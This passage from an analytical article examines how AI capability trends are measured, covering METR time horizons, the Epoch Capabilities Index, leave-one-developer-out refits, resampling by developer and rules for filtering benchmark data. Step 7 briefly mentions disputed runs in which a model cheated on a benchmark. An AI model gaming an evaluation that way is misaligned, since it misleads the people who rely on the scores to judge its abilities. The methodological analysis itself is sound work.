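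METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled contractors, who finished them faster than its other contractors would have. If so, the measured times for those tasks are too short, the horizon estimates for recent models are too low, and the true growth is faster than METR's estimate. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection, because it concerns the growth of the time horizon as well as its level. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the models could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also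 finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts.

Some of that gap comes from extrapolation, because Naam's benchmark figures are time horizons predicted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The slow growth is harder to dismiss, though staff may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down the success rate at every task length. His evidence makes METR's trend a poor guide to work inside AI companies, but it doesn't show that the trend is wrong for METR's own tasks.

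### Long-run growth and the recent acceleration

The long-run growth on those tasks is too large for these problems to explain. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling more than 14 times in seven years, or once every 177 days. If a favourable harness or an error in the human times had made Opus 4.6's horizon 2.3 times too long, correcting it would eliminate the model's lead over GPT-5.2 but only lengthen the doubling time to 193 days.

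The evidence for a recent acceleration is weaker. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* interprets the January results as growth of about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful attempts, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

Looking only at OpenAI's models removes any effect of Anthropic's arrival:

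| OpenAI models | Old suite (days) | New suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 203 | 222 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5 | 188 | 148 |

The 222-day figure combines GPT-2's old estimate with GPT-4's new one. On the old suite, OpenAI's pace barely changed after GPT-4. The new suite shows a clear speedup, mainly because its estimate of GPT-4's horizon is 35% lower than the old suite's and its estimate of GPT-5's is 55% higher. A change in task difficulty could explain a good part of that speedup, but a developer effect can't explain it.

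The time-horizon scale may also explain part of the faster rise of OpenAI's models, because Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty increases little between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes, near the bottom of that range, and about half of the doublings from GPT-4 to GPT-5 occurred within the range. Those doublings required comparatively little improvement, so the time horizons of OpenAI's models could have grown faster even if the models' abilities did not.

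However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are both well above 30 minutes, and the doubling time between them is close to 114 days on either suite. This is the best evidence in METR's January data that growth sped up, although the 95% interval, from 72 to 259 days, still includes the long-run rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear acceleration in several measures, including Epoch's own index, around when the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Together with the 3.6 months reported in November, these results make some acceleration likely on tasks with checkable answers, which are also best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

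## Selecting and filtering data before fitting a trend

In METR's data, whether OpenAI or Anthropic seemed to be improving faster could depend on the choice of models and task suite. Analysts can't avoid such choices, but they can make them before fitting a trend, so that the slope doesn't influence them. They can then refit the trend in several ways to see how much the choices mattered. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a good test case because Epoch AI publishes its full table of scores. OpenAI made 13 of the 18 models that led that table between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

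### Eight steps before fitting a line

1. State the target quantity. An estimate of the best available score needs only the leading models, while an estimate of the average developer's progress needs every developer's models, including weak ones. The cost is that a dataset chosen for one of these purposes usually can't support a claim about the other.

2. Write down the rules before looking at the slope. They should cover the start date, the minimum number of scores per model and which fit is the main one. Analysts who settle these later can drift towards the rules that give the slope they expected. When Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, it decided in advance to judge them mainly by how well they predicted scores up to six months ahead. The cost is inflexibility. If a benchmark turns out to be faulty, the analyst should change the rule and report the slope under both versions.

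3. Keep one entry per model, at one reasoning setting. A table that Epoch AI published with an analysis of how long each model led the index has at least five rows for Claude Opus 4.6, one per reasoning setting, all with the same score. A line fitted to every row would count that model five times. Model versions need similar care. An earlier table from Epoch AI has one entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scores 132.3 and set a record in May 2024. The current table separates the May version, at 127.2, from the September version, at 132.7, and neither set an overall record. A drawback of keeping each model's best setting is that it favours models that evaluators tried at many settings.

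4. Keep one version of the task suite. For a combined index, that means one edition of the table. Claude Fable 5 was just behind GPT-5.5 Pro in an edition from around June 2026 (161.00 to 161.29) but ahead in the September edition (162.48 to 161.71). The cost is often a shorter chart, because evaluators can't rerun models that developers have withdrawn.

5. Keep one harness, or link harnesses through bridging runs on models from several dates and developers. Without such runs, ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra belong on separate trends. Linking takes extra runs, and if the harness's effect varies widely between models, the analyst will still have two short trends instead of one long one.

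6. Label self-reported scores, and fit the trend with and without them, since selective publication could tilt the line. But deleting all of them would remove the newest models first, because a new model's earliest scores usually come from its developer.

7. Handle floors, ceilings and disputed runs by a stated rule. A score of 0% or 100% is best treated as a limit: the model's ability is at most, or at least, what the test can measure. *Censored regression* can fit a line to such limits, although the slope becomes less certain. For disputed runs, such as those in which a model cheated, the analyst can pick one scoring rule for the main fit and report what happens under the others.

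8. Define the frontier last, from the models that remain. Every earlier choice can change which models set records. Recomputing the frontier has a cost too, because it may then include models that never led the field.

A recent product launch shows why the reasoning setting and excluded runs matter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra ran at its "xhigh" setting and Fable 5.2 at its maximum. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model had taken over.

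Suppose Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on its 113 tasks. Counting the other nine as complete failures would lower its score to 46.3%, and counting them as complete successes would raise it to 53.7%, so Astra's lead could be anywhere from 1.8 to 9.2 points. Scoring both models on only the 113 tasks they share would avoid the problem, but it would drop nine tasks that may be unusual.

### Refitting the ECI without each developer

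Epoch AI's table contains finished index values, so an analyst can't use it to choose a harness, remove self-reported results or rescore disputed runs. It does allow the other choices. The calculations below use the edition of 1 September 2026 and these rules:

- The fit covers models released from January 2024 onwards. The table's last entries are from mid-August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.
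- A model sets a record if it scores higher than every earlier model in the table, including those from 2023.
- If several models came out on the same day, only the highest-scoring one can set a record.
- "Google DeepMind" and "Google DeepMind,Google", which the table lists separately, count as one developer.

Seventeen models set records under these rules: twelve from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google.

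The simplest fit is *pooled*, with one line through all the record-setters. A second version gives each developer its own intercept.

A *leave-one-developer-out test* removes all of one developer's models, recalculates the record-setters among the rest, and refits the line. Deleting OpenAI's points from the chart would leave only five models, but recalculating the record-setters gives 17, because models that were behind OpenAI's now set records.

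Fitting a trend to each developer's models separately gives a slope for each developer. Each fit uses the models that set a new record for that developer, because Google has only two models on the overall frontier and a line would pass exactly through both.

| Models kept | Points a year | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 15.8 | 17 |
| All developers, separate intercepts | 15.7 | 17 |
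| Without OpenAI | 15.3 | 17 |
| Without Anthropic | 16.6 | 16 |
| Without Google | 15.9 | 15 |
| OpenAI alone | 16.3 | 13 |
| Anthropic alone | 14.7 | 12 |
| Google alone | 14.5 | 9 |

Leaving out any one developer changes the slope by at most 0.8 points a year, or about 5%. Removing a developer other than these three would change nothing, because no other developer set a record.

The result without OpenAI's models is the most reassuring. Twelve of its 17 models, including DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and several Claude and Gemini models, were not in the pooled fit, yet the slope falls by only 0.5.

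Anthropic's three models are 18% of the points but have 37% of the partial leverage on the pooled slope, because Claude 3 Opus is the first point on the chart and Claude Fable 5 is the last. Google's two models are near the middle and have 3%. Removing Anthropic's models makes the fitted line steeper, because Llama 3.1-405B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o become record-setters and extend the flat early part of the chart.

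The separate slopes suggest that OpenAI improved 1.6 points a year faster than Anthropic. That difference isn't statistically significant, since its ordinary standard error is about 1.1. The three series also cover slightly different periods. Google's ends in August 2026 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, while OpenAI's ends in April with GPT-5.5 Pro.

### OpenAI's remaining influence on the index

Removing OpenAI's models from the fit does not remove their influence on the other models' scores, because OpenAI's results still helped determine the benchmarks' estimated difficulties.

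An OpenAI model also helps set the scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released 413 days later, at 150, so the index rises by 17.7 points a year between them by definition. Both models are on the pooled frontier, so the slope of around 16 partly reflects this choice of scale. The leave-one-out results show that other developers' models rose at about the same rate on that scale, but the number has little meaning outside the index.

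A stricter test would delete OpenAI's scores from the benchmark data, set the scale with a model other than GPT-5, and re-estimate the whole index. Because the units would change, the analyst would have to compare ratios, such as one year's growth relative to the previous year's. A large change in those ratios would mean that the apparent stability depended on OpenAI's scores.

### Resampling developers

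A bootstrap normally resamples individual models, which treats them as independent. *Resampling by developer* instead draws whole developers at random, with replacement, and refits the trend to their models. The spread of the resulting slopes is meant to show how much the estimated slope depends on which developers are included.

With OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each resample consists of three draws. Drawing a developer twice adds no new models to the frontier, so there are only seven possible results:

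| Developers drawn | Points a year | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Google only | 14.5 | 4% |
| Anthropic only | 14.7 | 4% |
| Anthropic and Google | 15.4 | 22% |
| All three | 15.8 | 22% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15.9 | 22% |
| OpenAI and Google | 16.2 | 22% |
| OpenAI only | 16.3 | 4% |

(The pairs leave out all the smaller developers as well, so two of them differ slightly from the leave-one-out results.)

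The 95% interval from this procedure is 14.5 to 16.3, the lowest and highest values in the table. Drawing more resamples would not add new values, because three developers allow only seven possible results. A fourth developer would raise that number to 15, which is still far too few for a reliable interval. With three or four developers, it is better to publish the separate slopes without an interval.

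More developers make the method more useful, but they also change the target quantity, because most of them never lead. Eight developers in Epoch AI's table have at least six records of their own since January 2024, with the first in that year. Their separate slopes are:

| Developer | Points a year | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16.3 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 14.7 | 12 |
| Google | 14.5 | 9 |
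| Meta | 14.5 | 7 |
| Alibaba | 14.0 | 9 |
| xAI | 13.7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 12.4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 10.2 | 6 |

The eight slopes average 13.8 points a year, about 2 points below the frontier's rate. A standard 95% interval for the average, which treats the slopes as independent, runs from 12.3 to 15.3. Leaving out Mistral raises the average to 14.3, a bigger change than leaving out OpenAI, which lowers it to 13.4.

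That interval assumes the eight developers resemble a random sample from some wider field, which is doubtful. Companies that stopped releasing competitive models have dropped out, so the average covers only the survivors and is probably too high for the field as a whole. Moonshot is missing because it had no model in the table before July 2025. Cai and colleagues similarly caution that the model families in their scaling law are a working grouping, and that their uncertainty estimates depend on the statistical model instead of on random sampling of families.

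### Why Epoch AI's trend is slower

Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year comes from the same table, but it is lower than the pooled slope of 15.8 because of how Epoch AI defines the frontier. It divides the models into a reasoning series and a non-reasoning series, and a model only has to beat earlier models in its own series to count as frontier. All models up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, count as non-reasoning except seven named ones, and all later models count as reasoning.

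The reasoning series starts with o1-mini in September 2024. From then on, its 13 members are exactly the models that set overall records, so the two approaches differ only in the four earlier record-setters: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leaving out those four lowers the slope from 15.8 to 14.2, twice the change from leaving out any developer.

On the day o1-mini came out, Epoch AI's reasoning line was at 137.3 and its non-reasoning line was at about 132.6. A single line starting in early 2024 is steeper because its slope includes that gap of nearly 5 points. Epoch AI instead treats the gap as a one-time jump between two lines. The two lines are better for a forecast if the jump won't recur, while the single line better describes how much the best score has risen since early 2024.

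Epoch AI's trend also passes the leave-one-developer-out test. Its slope is 13.9 without OpenAI (11 models), 14.0 without Anthropic (12 models) and 14.2 without Google (11 models). OpenAI made ten of the 13 models in the original series, so the small change in slope when OpenAI's models are removed is good evidence that the slope since late 2024 is not specific to OpenAI.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

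Epoch AI's claim that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024 depends on data from before the change. The public index leaves out models released before 2023, so Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021 and accepted three benchmark scores instead of four for the oldest models. It then fitted two connected lines to the 17 record-setting models, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. In the best fit, progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024.

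The 90% interval for the speedup was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI resampled the frontier data 2,000 times, and two lines scored better than a single line in 80% or 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. It resampled individual models, so it didn't test whether the result depended on one developer.

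We can test this by removing OpenAI's models. The table below gives the slope in points a year before and after 8 April 2024, with the number of models in brackets. The slopes come from two separately fitted lines, so the figures for all developers differ slightly from Epoch AI's. The longer table gives no date for Claude Instant, so the fit uses the August 2023 date from the current table.

| Data | Before | After |
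|---|---|---|
| From December 2021, all developers | 9.0 (6) | 15.9 (11) |
| From December 2021, without OpenAI | 7.9 (8) | 15.3 (8) |
| From 2023, all developers | 9.3 (3) | 15.8 (16) |
| From 2023, without OpenAI | 16.2 (5) | 15.5 (16) |

The speedup remains if the analyst removes only OpenAI's models or only the oldest models, but it disappears if the analyst removes both. This is because GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, as Epoch AI notes, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by only 0.3 points, so the best score hardly moved for a year. Meanwhile, other developers were catching up quickly, from 109.7 for Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus a year later.

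The "before" slope of 16.2 is fragile because it is based on five models with quite uncertain scores. For example, the 90% interval for PaLM 2-L runs from 106 to 127. Starting at GPT-4's release date would drop LLaMA-65B and lower the slope to 13.4. The same start date would lower the slope for all developers from 9.3 to 0.3, based on only two models. The longer data are also limited, because five of the eight early non-OpenAI models came out between December 2021 and April 2022.

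There is decent evidence that the best available score began rising faster in 2024, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI's competitors also began improving faster then. Epoch AI also found accelerations in METR's time horizons and in a mathematics index, but those results would need the same test before they could settle whether competitors sped up.

### When filtering goes too far

Each filter removes information along with a possible distortion, and an overly strict one can remove the leading model. Suppose an analyst leaves out OpenAI's expensive "Pro" models because most other developers have no equivalent. The slope since early 2024 barely changes, from 15.8 to 15.3. But the best score in late April 2026 becomes GPT-5.5's 158.7 instead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.7, an error equal to about 11 weeks of progress. The filter is reasonable for comparing developers' standard products but wrong for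 measuring what the best system could do.

Missing scores can unintentionally have the same effect. Epoch AI's June table lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without an index value, so the model could not appear on that frontier however capable it was. A rule that accepts only independent test results would exclude many new models for their first weeks or months, and these are the models policymakers most want to know about.

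Analysts can also distort a trend by choosing data based on the result it gives. An analyst who expects slow progress might start the chart in September 2024 (14.2 points a year), while one who expects fast progress might start it in early 2024 (15.8). Both start dates are defensible, so analysts have to choose one before fitting the trend. Deleting a model because it is far from the line is worse. If that model was the first sign of a change of pace, the fitted line won't show the change and its error interval will be misleadingly narrow.

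Keeping only record-setting models also selects by outcome, since luck helps a model set a record. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with mainline numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chosen by name instead of by score. It also tried a daily series made by drawing straight lines between successive records, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Its main conclusions held under each method. Selecting by name also has a weakness, because companies decide which models deserve a new number.

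Finally, strict filters can leave too little data to detect an acceleration. Suppose progress speeds up from 14 to 17 points a year, and scores scatter around each line with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, about the same as in the pooled fit. If the models come out at even intervals, the chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the two slopes is roughly:

| Data on each side of the change | Chance of detecting it |
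|---|---|
| 8 models over two years | 80% |
| 4 models over two years | 62% |
| 4 models over one year | 20% |

The real chances are lower because the analyst also has to estimate the scatter. Halving the period the models cover does much more harm than halving the number of models. Old models are therefore valuable even if their scores are noisy, and rerunning a few of them is often better than adding recent ones.

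Epoch AI had this problem with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. A single straight line fitted the results best, with no sign of acceleration. But Epoch AI warns that it had limited power to detect a break, because only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models. It also suggests that progress may not have accelerated because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that recent training has not focused on. The data are not enough to show which explanation is right.

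### Matching the data to the claim

| Claim | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| This was the best system available on a given date | Scores for all the leading models, each in a strong harness; no trend line |
| The frontier is rising at a certain rate | Record-setters from one suite version and comparable harnesses, refitted without each developer |
| One developer is improving at a certain rate | That developer's models from a single fit, with model classes shown separately |
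| The average developer is improving at a certain rate | Separate slopes for many developers, including those that never lead, with weights fixed in advance |
| One developer is improving faster than another | Both developers' models over the same period, on the same tasks and in the same harnesses |
| Progress has sped up | Several years of data on each side of the change, a start date fixed in advance, and a refit without each developer |
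| The models improved, apart from their harnesses | Old and new models run in the same harness, preferably in more than one |
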